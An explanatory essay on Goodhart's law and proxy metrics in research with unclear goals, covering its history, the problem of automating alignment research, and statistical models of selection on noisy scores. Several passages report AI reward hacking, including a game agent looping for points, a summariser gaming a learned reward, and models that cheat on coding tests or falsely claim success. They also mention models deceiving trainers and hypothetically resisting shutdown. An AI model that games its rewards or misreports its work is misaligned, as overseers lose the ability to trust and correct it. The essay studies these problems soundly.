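# Metrics and incentives in research whose objective is unclear

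## Goals, measures and rewards in research

Universities, funding agencies and companies reward researchers largely for things they can count: papers, citations, grants won, and scores on a shared test. They usually want something else from the research, such as an explanation, a treatment or a safe machine. In some fields it is easy to check whether the count tracks the goal. In others, nobody can say exactly what success would be, or nobody can observe it soon enough to guide the work. Economists, scholars who study science, and computer scientists have all written about what happens in these fields, mostly in separate literatures and under different names.

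Suppose a charitable foundation wants "understanding of ageing". It cannot buy understanding directly, so it gives laboratories three-year grants and renews the grant of every laboratory that publishes six papers on ageing in that time. The arrangement has five parts.

| Term | Meaning | In the ageing programme |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What a piece of research is ultimately for, whether or not anyone can state or measure it | Understanding of ageing |
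| Proxy | Something observable that stands in for the objective | Published papers on ageing |
| Metric | A proxy in the form of a number | Papers per laboratory in three years |
| Target | A value of a metric, or a stated milestone, that someone asks people to reach | Six papers |
| Reward | What the people doing the work get for the result | Renewal of the grant |

A proxy can diverge from its objective before anyone sets a target, offers a reward or games the measure. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who searched electronic medical records for the factors that best predicted a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including an accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, made no medical sense. The records held no direct information about strokes, only billing codes, and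 getting a code depended on having insurance, finding time to see a doctor and receiving the right test. As a result, the statistical model mostly identified people who use a lot of health care.

A metric also differs from a target. A hospital has to know how long patients spend in its emergency department to operate safely, whether or not it has a target. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's emergency department target, treats the target as a constraint that outsiders impose, using the measure to promote some aim. The six-hour target was meant to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give every patient a six-hour wait.

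Rewards and punishments give people more reason to game a measure. Thomas and Uminsky recount that when England's health service put heavy pressure on its hospitals to meet a waiting-time target in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff into the emergency department, and some left patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of the patients, 69% said they had been.

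The ageing foundation could count papers for its annual report and probably do little harm. Once it renews grants based on the count, it creates optimisation pressure, a term writers on the subject use for how hard people, institutions or algorithms push to raise a metric. Rewards can also be given without a metric, as when a prize committee reads the work, argues about it and awards money. The committee's verdict is still a proxy, because neither the committee nor the foundation can observe "understanding" directly.

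### Who rewards research, and in what currency

Researchers earn posts and promotions from universities, grants from funding agencies, publication in journals, and citations and prestige from other researchers. In fields that need expensive machines, access to them is also a reward. AI researchers compete for computing power, and a project that gets none may not happen. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a legal study of recommender systems, describes how researchers whose livelihoods depend on measurable output change their idea of what counts as quality and work on their "track record", while managers replace skilled judgment of the content with indicators.

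Most rewards in research also serve as measures. A citation is a small reward to the author who receives it, and it adds to the count that may decide that author's next post. A grant pays for staff, who write papers that support the next application. A laboratory that does well on the measure early therefore gets the resources to do well on it later, whether or not its early work made progress toward the objective.

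AI systems receive rewards in a narrower sense. A trained AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training software runs the program on many examples, scores the output and adjusts the numbers to improve the score. In one family of methods, reinforcement learning, developers call that score the reward, and its only role is to determine which adjustments the software makes. Thomas and Uminsky observe that in deep learning, the dominant way of building such models, the measure is the target by definition.

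The results can closely resemble those in the English hospitals. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to loop endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, instead of finishing the race. Computer scientists use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes another case, from an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues on summarising text. Human ratings of summaries are slow to collect, so the experimenters trained a second model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as the reward. With enough training, the summariser scored highly with the predictor but poorly with people.

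Developers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Organisers often publish the scores as a ranking, or leaderboard. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how such a score can lose its value. Researchers check on some early systems that the score tracks the quality they care about. Other teams then build new systems mainly to raise the score. The new systems no longer resemble the early ones, so the original check does not apply to them, and the score's validity can "wear off" without anyone noticing.

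Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, though researchers dispute the term's exact meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says alignment is difficult because nobody can write down complex human values mathematically, so developers train on proxies. Alignment researchers therefore study flawed proxies, and they also need a proxy for their own progress.

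### Goodhart, Campbell, Ravetz and Strathern

The best-known warning about this came from central banking. In 1968 the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England, where the pressing question was whether anyone could predict how much money the public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank had him test this on British data and that the relationship looked "quite stable". If demand for money was predictable and fell as interest rates rose, the Bank could control the money supply with interest rates alone. The Bank used Goodhart's work as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, which it did in 1971.

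Lending and the broad measure of money, which included interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted, so the equation had failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart himself thinks the new rules had changed how banks behaved. Now free to compete, they offered such attractive interest on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The narrow measure of money continued to behave predictably. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

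Goodhart noticed a pattern in other countries that had similar trouble. Their central banks had adopted monetary targets as a manageable intermediate step towards controlling inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money with the steadiest record. The chosen measure's relationship then almost always broke down worst. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. His later encyclopedia entry, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

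Goodhart's observation is stronger than its modest presentation suggests, though it falls well short of a law. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of the early 1970s could have upset any monetary equation. But they also affected the measures that central banks had not chosen, and by Goodhart's account those measures held up better. Choosing the measure that looked best would also lead to some disappointment by chance alone, but chance would normally bring its performance back towards that of the others, not below it.

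The American economist Robert Lucas made a related and more formal point at about the same time: people's decisions depend on the policy in force, so an equation fitted under an old policy can mislead anyone planning a new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this "Lucas critique" and adds that the authorities' own behaviour can change too. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation by those they regulate. The ageing foundation has the same temptation, because six papers from every laboratory would look like a success for the foundation as well.

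The psychologist Donald Campbell developed his version through the evaluation of social programmes. He had begun to formulate it by 1969 and published it in the 1970s. It holds that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it is there to monitor. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, a school district in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them by each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. In the terms of the table above, they claimed that the metric had been the objective.

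Campbell described how police "clearance rates", the share of crimes solved, distorted sentencing as well as crime statistics. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the rate. Some of the confessions were probably false.

The philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz reached a similar conclusion in a 1971 book on the social problems of science, though he didn't propose a law. When a task's goals are complex, sophisticated or subtle, he argued, the people skilled enough to do it properly can use the same skill to serve their own goals at the task's expense, while appearing to do what their superiors asked. He worried about quality control as science grew into an industry, and about scientists who cared more for grants and power than for the quality of their research. In his account, the ethos of a community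 of peers did much to protect quality, but he doubted that this ethos would survive.

The wording that most people now quote came later still. In 1996, Keith Hoskin wrote in a piece on accountability that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the familiar form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She argued that the auditing of British universities had acquired "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Her example was the upper second-class degree, which does less to tell students apart as more people come to expect that every student will get one, even if no one cheats. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* rightly notes that Strathern's sentence lets people apply the law well beyond economics. But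 her sentence also drops Goodhart's reference to a statistical relationship and presents as certain what he said would only "tend to" happen.

Credit for Goodhart's law is disputed, as *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* notes. It traces the wider theme to Robert Merton's 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action, and to Steven Kerr's management paper on the folly of "rewarding A, while hoping for B". How the formulations differ matters more than when they appeared. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail because the rules had changed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write that wider use may have made the term ambiguous, and they distinguish several mechanisms behind it.

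Some AI researchers have since turned the two names into technical labels. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses "Goodhart regime" for cases where an AI system shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluator checks, and "Campbell regime" for cases where it also produces work that is harder for the evaluator to assess. Checking more things helps in the Goodhart regime but may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime, because a capable system could degrade the evaluation faster than anyone improves it. This part of the paper is conjecture, and the labels don't match the history exactly, since Campbell's own examples include plain teaching to the test, which fits the Goodhart label.

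Of the four, Ravetz is the most relevant to research with an unclear objective. Everyone at the Sydney conference knew roughly what inflation was, and statisticians published it, so the failure of the monetary equations was visible within two years. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator caught the contractors. The ageing foundation has no published measure of "understanding" to compare with its count of papers, so it might not find out if the count stopped tracking understanding.

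### Why anyone measures

None of these writers concluded that people should stop measuring. Campbell wanted better safeguards, such as outside evaluators and the use of several indicators, each acknowledged to be imperfect. There are strong reasons to use metrics, especially among people who do not know one another.

David Manheim's Ribbonfarm essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016) names three things that measurement can replace: intuition, trust and an understanding of a complex system. The foundation that funds ageing research is short of all three. Its programme officer may not be a biologist, has never met most of the applicants, and has to compare a laboratory that studies worms with one that follows elderly patients. A count of papers at least lets an outsider compare them. It also gives an unknown applicant from an obscure university evidence that a well-connected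 rival cannot dismiss.

Relying on personal judgment instead of metrics can lead to favouritism. An Oxford University Press blog post (2013) critical of the craze for targets in British government says that officials hoped to bypass human judgment because they believed it could never be free of prejudice. They could not bypass it entirely, since somebody has to choose what to count, but their worry about prejudice was sound. Even *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015), an attack on the culture of measurement, concedes that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal experience and expertise.

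Metrics also let researchers who don't know each other coordinate. Two laboratories that measure lifespan in the same way can build on each other's results without agreeing on what "healthier" means, and a shared benchmark lets AI developers do the same. Metrics can also provide faster feedback. A trial of whether a drug lengthens human life could outlast the careers of the people who began it, while researchers can count papers every year and compute a training score many times a second. Fast feedback on a rough proxy can be more useful than slow feedback on the real objective, at least while the proxy still tracks that objective.

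*Building less-flawed metrics* credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine, education and academia, and argues that this success encouraged the careless overuse behind the well-known failures. *Beyond Targets* notes that the studies which exposed the perverse effects of hospital targets also found real improvements. The foundation can only choose among imperfect methods, such as a paper count or a panel of senior biologists who trained half the applicants. Showing that a metric falls short of the objective, as critics often do, does not settle that choice, because which method does less damage depends on the field.

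How useful metrics and incentives are in a research field depends a good deal on how well anyone can state the field's goal. One British target from the 1990s, listed by Oxford University Press, told the country's atomic energy body to raise its share of favourable media coverage by 43.9 per cent. The number is silly, but someone could check it by going through newspapers. The Foreign Office had a target for "global peace and stability", which is much harder to measure.

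## What makes a research objective unclear

"Global peace and stability" is hard to measure partly because diplomats lack good instruments for it and partly because they disagree about what it would be. Better statistics might provide the instruments but would not settle the disagreement. Research goals have similar problems. A goal may be clear but hard to measure, people may disagree about what it is, or nobody may yet have the concepts to state it. A goal may also be clear enough, but nobody can observe success safely or soon enough to guide the work.

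### Four conditions

Suppose the ageing foundation narrows its aim from "understanding" to finding a drug that adds healthy years to people's lives. Researchers could give the drug to half of several thousand middle-aged volunteers, give the others a placebo, and count the years each person lives without serious illness. The count would take decades, so they would meanwhile rely on proxies such as blood pressure or the lifespan of mice. Those proxies might mislead them, but a finished trial would reveal the error, and later researchers could choose better ones. People could argue about whether someone with well-controlled diabetes counts as healthy, but a drug that worked well would probably add healthy years under most reasonable definitions.

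A research objective is unclear when people disagree about it, cannot yet conceptualise it, or cannot observe it in time to guide the work. Being hard to measure doesn't make an objective unclear on its own. The drug example meets this definition only because its result comes so late.

People disagree about what counts as fair, and perfect data may not settle the dispute. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. In one group, 50 of every 100 defendants will reoffend, and in another, 20 will. The software catches 80% of future reoffenders in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in both groups do reoffend. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, which is 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, which is 5%. When reoffending rates differ, an imperfect program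 generally cannot equalise all three figures, so somebody has to decide which error matters most. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the limits of benchmarks, cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova of this kind of conflict.

The term "artificial general intelligence" causes a similar dispute. Some people mean an AI that can do most paid work, and others mean one that learns unfamiliar tasks as readily as a person does, so two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

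Early investigators of heat had a different problem, which was that they had not separated temperature from quantity of heat. Before thermometers, they could feel that one object was hotter than another but could not measure by how much. A cup of boiling water is hotter than a lukewarm bath, yet the bath can melt far more ice. Anyone who tried to find out which had "more heat" would have got contradictory results, and voting on a definition would not have helped until someone drew the distinction. Lotfi and colleagues suspect that parts of AI research are in this position, and they cite Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who argue that existing human language cannot describe what AI systems do. This is hard to confirm, because people who lack a concept usually notice noisy data or an argument that goes nowhere, rather than the missing concept.

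Whether a very capable AI would behave well when it could do serious harm is hard to test, even though the question can be stated without any new concept. People who disagree about ethics can agree that an AI that kills people to avoid being switched off has behaved badly. The direct test would be to give the AI the power to do harm and watch, which nobody could responsibly do. Developers can run simulations instead, but an AI might act differently when the stakes are real. The AI may also not exist yet. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes finding concrete work that can be done today as a central challenge, since AI will have radically transformed any world in which the research matters.

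Alignment meets several of these conditions, and even its end point is in dispute. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith defines a solution in a way he admits is "somewhat deviant".

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, asked half a century ago whether computers could handle problems that lack a definite form. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features that make a problem well structured:

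1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider on the way.
3. The solver can represent the moves between states, including moves that it might consider but could not legally make.
4. The solver can represent anything it may learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
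6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these features. There is a definite test for whether a drug adds healthy years, but it is barely practical to carry out. Fairness has no agreed test. Early investigators of heat had no way to represent what there was to learn, and a developer who is unsure how a powerful AI would act cannot accurately predict what releasing it would do.

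Simon denied that there was a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Chess has exact rules and, in principle, a best move in every position, but no player could compute it, so the programs of the time maximised an approximate score instead. Choosing a single move was then a well-defined calculation, but playing a whole game was not, because the opponent's replies kept changing the problem. Simon thought an architect designing a house worked in much the same way, turning a vague commission into a series of definite tasks, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. He concluded that most problems are ill-structured at first and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Whoever writes a benchmark or a grant target does some of this preparation, and may decide what the problem is before the researchers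 begin.

Simon also saw no reason to think computers would need new kinds of problem-solving for ill-structured problems. His argument applies better to the architect than to the investigators of heat. The architect fills gaps in the brief from memory, handbooks and specialists, so somebody already knows each missing requirement. Simon's other example, a robot that moves through a real environment, can discover things nobody told it by noticing when its actions have unexpected effects. But it can do this only if it can make mistakes and carry on. His method is therefore least useful when nobody has the necessary concept yet, or when the first serious mistake could prevent any further attempts.

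*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), published the same year, called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science had learned to solve. Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy cannot be meaningfully correct or false. Simon's architect has a client who can accept or reject the house, while a city planner answers to residents who want different things. An ill-structured problem need not be wicked, since physicists can struggle with one while agreeing entirely about what they want to know.

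### Sorting research by how people check it

Recent writers on AI have drawn narrower distinctions, mainly to work out which kinds of research AI systems could safely take over. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three domains by how people evaluate it:

- **Number go up.** Evaluators ask whether a crisp, quantitative metric improved. Carlsmith's standard example is a model's error in predicting text from the internet.
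- **Normal science.** Evaluators ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is right. They can draw on experiments, on formal methods, or on both.
- **Conceptual research.** Neither experiments nor formal methods help much by the time someone has to judge the work, so evaluators have to think and argue. Philosophy and forecasting the long-term future are typical.

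The categories describe how work can be checked, not how much talent it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. A forecast about the 2040s can eventually be checked, but too late for someone who must act on it now. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research, where disagreements persist. Work can also change category. Speculation about AI systems that deceive their trainers became partly testable once models were capable enough to experiment on.

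*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies tasks, rather than whole domains, as crisp or fuzzy. It follows a distinction that Leike drew in 2024 in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

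Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, so Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". They give the example of combining evidence from many studies. Ten papers may each suggest that an AI is safe, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do alignment research to make errors like this without anyone catching them.

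Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that one component of fuzziness may be dangerous feedback, which makes a task "unsafe to verify". Someone testing a drug can try it on cells in a dish, which is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients, or give it to patients, which is informative but may kill them. An AI meant to make money can practise with a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then a whole company, with the risk rising at each step. Griffin argues that a developer can take these steps gradually and learn from each, but nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and correct it after the catastrophe.

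Lotfi and colleagues distinguish research problems by where the standard of success comes from. Some tasks come with a standard: the rules of Go exist before anyone builds a program to play it, and a photograph either contains a bird or doesn't. For other problems, people have to construct the standard through deliberation. Lotfi and colleagues put alignment, interpretability and safety in this second group, but exclude constraints such as energy use, which engineers can measure.

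The classifications differ even on a task as simple as recognising an object in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues call it fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what makes an image show a bus. Lotfi and colleagues use nearly the same example, recognising a bird, to illustrate a problem with a definite answer. Both are right, because people can reliably recognise a correct answer without being able to state a rule for it. A task can therefore be fuzzy, with no clear criteria, and still have a true answer rather than a subjective one.

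The difference matters to anyone who wants to turn human judgments into a metric. For recognizing buses, a developer can pay people to label thousands of pictures and score a program against the labels, which is the kind of preparation Simon described. For fairness, more labels mostly show more accurately how people disagree. For a hard-to-supervise task, the labels may agree and be wrong, in which case collecting more of them makes people more confident in the error.

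### Does alignment differ in kind from capability research?

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Lotfi and colleagues argue that alignment differs in kind because it has no standard of success until people construct one. Bowkis and colleagues instead stress the lack of feedback. A capability researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark and adjusts the training, while an alignment researcher can't directly observe what matters most, which is whether a powerful model would do something terrible once released.

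The post *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only the final goal of safety research is unusually hard to verify. Other researchers can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, whether it led to further work, and whether a tool does its job under stated assumptions, about as well as they can in any field. No one can train an AI on "does this cure Alzheimer's" either, because the answer takes too long. In capability research, it is easy to see that a test score improved but much harder to know whether the test measures the right thing, since developers can overfit to a test or choose one that makes their method look good.

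Much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science. Carlsmith considers the field unusually well suited to experiments because researchers can inspect the inside of a model and test hypotheses at computer speed, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Researchers can already observe and measure some misalignment without risking a disaster. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and stop early while reporting that they have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

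The comparison with Alzheimer's fails at the last step, because a drug trial eventually shows whether the drug works, and researchers can try again if it doesn't. The harm from a failed drug is mostly confined to the volunteers, and researchers learn which of their earlier proxies misled them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has usually corrected its errors through repeated attempts like these, as when physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. If the first decisive evidence about a superintelligent AI is a catastrophe, researchers may not get a second attempt.

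How much this matters depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to much more capable ones, which Griffin treats as one of the main underlying disagreements. If capabilities grow in small steps and each model resembles the last, developers can check their methods on every generation, and alignment is like medicine, but harder. If a model suddenly gains abilities its predecessors lacked, such as recognising when it is being tested, earlier results could be worth little when they are needed. On present evidence, alignment as a whole differs from capability research in degree, though the question of how an AI would use the power to cause irreversible harm may differ in kind as long as nobody can test it safely.

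### The objection that intelligence was undefined too

AI has advanced even though researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence in 1955, when the Dartmouth proposal set out the new field's ambitions, and still have none. Perhaps alignment researchers should also stop worrying about definitions, choose some reasonable tests and improve on them.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that AI researchers succeeded because they stopped asking what intelligence is and measured what systems could do on tasks whose answers did not depend on the evaluator. Decades of use then gave them confidence that better scores accompanied real progress. Alignment has no such record, and researchers who adopt a metric now would move faster towards "whichever operationalization happens to gain traction first".

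A research objective is unclear when people disagree about what would count as progress toward it. For example, people who disagree about which errors are unfair have no agreed way to judge whether a court's software has become fairer. A missing definition doesn't always cause this problem: translation programs can improve without anyone defining intelligence, because readers of both languages can see that the translations are better.

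But it goes too far as a general answer. Early users of benchmarks also started without decades of validation, so the lack of a track record isn't by itself a reason not to start. Much alignment work can likewise proceed without settling the definition. Someone who asks an AI to run a set of tests can find out whether it ran them, whatever "aligned" means, and developers who reduce false reports of success can learn from ordinary use whether the improvement is real. They can't learn from ordinary use how a model would behave if it had the power to do irreversible harm. A better definition of alignment would not solve that problem, because the obstacle is the lack of safe feedback.

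## How a measure comes apart from the goal

A measure can fail without anyone cheating. If the ageing foundation funds the laboratories with the most papers, some of the winners will have been lucky (regressional Goodhart), and others may do a kind of work in which a high count means little (extremal Goodhart). The foundation's own actions can break the link between papers and understanding (causal Goodhart), and laboratories can break it on purpose (adversarial Goodhart). These four mechanisms, named by Manheim and Garrabrant, often operate together, but separating them helps because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Counting papers more accurately, for example, will not stop a laboratory from splitting one study into three.

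### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, so it affects every inexact metric. In the simplest model, the score M equals the true value G plus a random error. A project with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a positive error, so its true value will usually be lower than its score. A laboratory that published nine papers in three years may be excellent, or several long projects may have happened to finish in that period.

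Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a metric beyond the range in which anyone checked it. Suppose a panel of biologists reads the work of laboratories that publish between two and eight papers and finds that the more productive ones do better science. The foundation can infer little from this about a laboratory that publishes forty. It may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or the relationship may change at some point, perhaps because no group can run forty careful experiments in three years. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the second case to wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

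Causal Goodhart happens when someone using a metric intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Good laboratories may have published more because they had good ideas, which led to both understanding and papers. If the foundation now pays for a professional writer in every laboratory, the number of papers will rise without any increase in ideas. This can happen even when the person intervening understood the original system, just as someone with a perfect model of the wind in a valley can make the model obsolete by filling the valley with windmills.

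Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A laboratory that wants its grant renewed can split one experiment into several papers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Outsiders can also exploit a metric without being offered a reward. A drug company might give free data and technicians to every laboratory that studies its compound. Those laboratories would publish more, and the foundation would favour research on the compound without having decided to.

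### Picking the top one per cent

The cost of noise is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose the foundation scores thousands of proposals, and that scores and true values jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, so that 0 is average and about one proposal in six lies above 1. Let r be the correlation between score and true value, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The expected true value of a proposal with score p is then:

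E[G | M = p] = r × p

The formula holds because the true value equals r times the score plus a remainder that is unrelated to the score and averages zero. The top 1% of proposals score about 2.67 on average, so their average true value is about 1.33 if r is 0.5 and 0.53 if r is 0.2.

| Share funded | Average score | Average true value if r = 0.5 | Average true value if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
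| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.67 |

Even a poor metric is useful here. When r is 0.2, the errors have 24 times the variance of the true values, yet the funded proposals are still half a standard deviation better on average than proposals picked by lottery. Being more selective keeps improving the funded proposals, although it also widens the gap between their scores and their true values. Noise alone therefore leads to disappointment, but using the metric does not make a funder worse off.

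All this assumes that r stays the same when the foundation starts using the score, but the other three mechanisms give reason to doubt that.

### When nobody can observe the true value

A drug company can estimate r for its early laboratory tests by comparing past compounds' scores with their later results in patients. The ageing foundation cannot make this comparison, so it cannot tell which column of the table applies to it.

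A fall in r also does not show up in the count. Suppose laboratories learn to write papers in ways that raise their count, and r drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The funded 1% still score 2.67 standard deviations above average on the count, and the total number of papers probably rises, but the average value of the funded work falls by 60%. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, argues that this kind of decline would stay hidden for as long as the proxy remained the main tool for evaluating the system.

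Even if the foundation could learn the true value of the work it funded, it could still misjudge the metric without knowing the value of the work it rejected. With r at 0.5 across all proposals, the correlation within the top 1% is only about 0.18, because the winners' scores are so similar. The foundation might conclude that the metric had never worked, when it had already been most useful in separating the winners from everyone else.

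A second measure can help the foundation estimate r, the correlation between a score and the true value, under an assumption that is hard to check. If two reviewers make errors of the same size, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the true value, the correlation between their scores is r². If their scores correlate at 0.25, each reviewer has an r of 0.5. But if both trained in the same laboratory and learned the same prejudices there, their scores will correlate more strongly and the foundation will overestimate r. The foundation can't check for shared prejudices without the true values, which it lacks.

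Braganza suggests looking at qualities that play little part in the competition, such as whether other scientists can reproduce a result, because researchers have had less reason to distort them. Reproducibility isn't the same as understanding, but a field whose paper counts rise while its results stop replicating has probably got worse. Braganza points out that proxies tend to include whatever is easiest to quantify, so the damage is mostly to things that are hard to quantify. Much of the evidence of that damage therefore comes from interviews, surveys and editorials, which defenders of a metric can easily dismiss as anecdotes.

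### When strong selection helps, stalls or harms

Assuming that errors are normally distributed is optimistic, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Many real quantities take extreme values more often. If two people have an extreme combined height, both are probably tall, but if they have an extreme combined fortune, one of them is probably very rich. Statisticians call the distribution of fortunes heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0.

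El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show why this matters. They write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error, and mostly assume that ξ is independent of G. They keep only the candidates that score above a threshold and examine what happens as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. The main cases are as follows.

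| Assumptions about true value G and error ξ | Average true value of the winners as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising |
| G spread evenly from 0 to 1, ξ exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level |
| G spread evenly from 0 to 1, ξ a power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Both power laws, ξ with the thinner tail, independent | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an almost perfect guide |
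| G exponential, ξ a power law that tends to be larger when G is low | Falls to its minimum |

If the error is exponential, raising the threshold by one point cuts every candidate's chance of passing by the same proportion. Once the threshold is so high that nobody can pass without some luck, raising it further doesn't change the mix of candidates who pass. If the error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, doubling the size of a large error divides its probability by a fixed number. A single very large error can then carry any candidate over the threshold, and a true value between 0 and 1 hardly affects who passes.

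Kwa and colleagues prove more general versions. Suppose that error and true value are independent, that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then E[G | M ≥ t] approaches E[G] as the threshold t rises, so extreme selection ends up no better than choosing at random, an outcome they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error instead has a tail thinner than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the winners' average true value grows without limit.

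Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law "benign" when the correlation between score and value among the winners fades to zero but value keeps rising. They call it "weak" when the winners' value stays below its maximum, and "strong" when selection drives it to its minimum. When value and error are normally distributed, the law is benign even if the two are related, as long as value varies more than error, which guarantees that score and value start out positively correlated.

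El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that over-optimisation can harm the goal even when a metric's errors are independent of true value. This is true in the sense that a stricter threshold can do worse than a milder one. But choosing by score can do worse on average than choosing at random only if the size of the error depends on the true value, because with independent errors a higher true value always makes a given score easier to reach.

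In research, the size of the errors may often depend on the quality of the work. A careless laboratory makes bigger errors than a careful one, so the most spectacular results may come disproportionately from careless laboratories. A funder that looked only for spectacular results would then be selecting for carelessness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an extreme example in which worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. The average true value of the selected candidates goes to minus infinity, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

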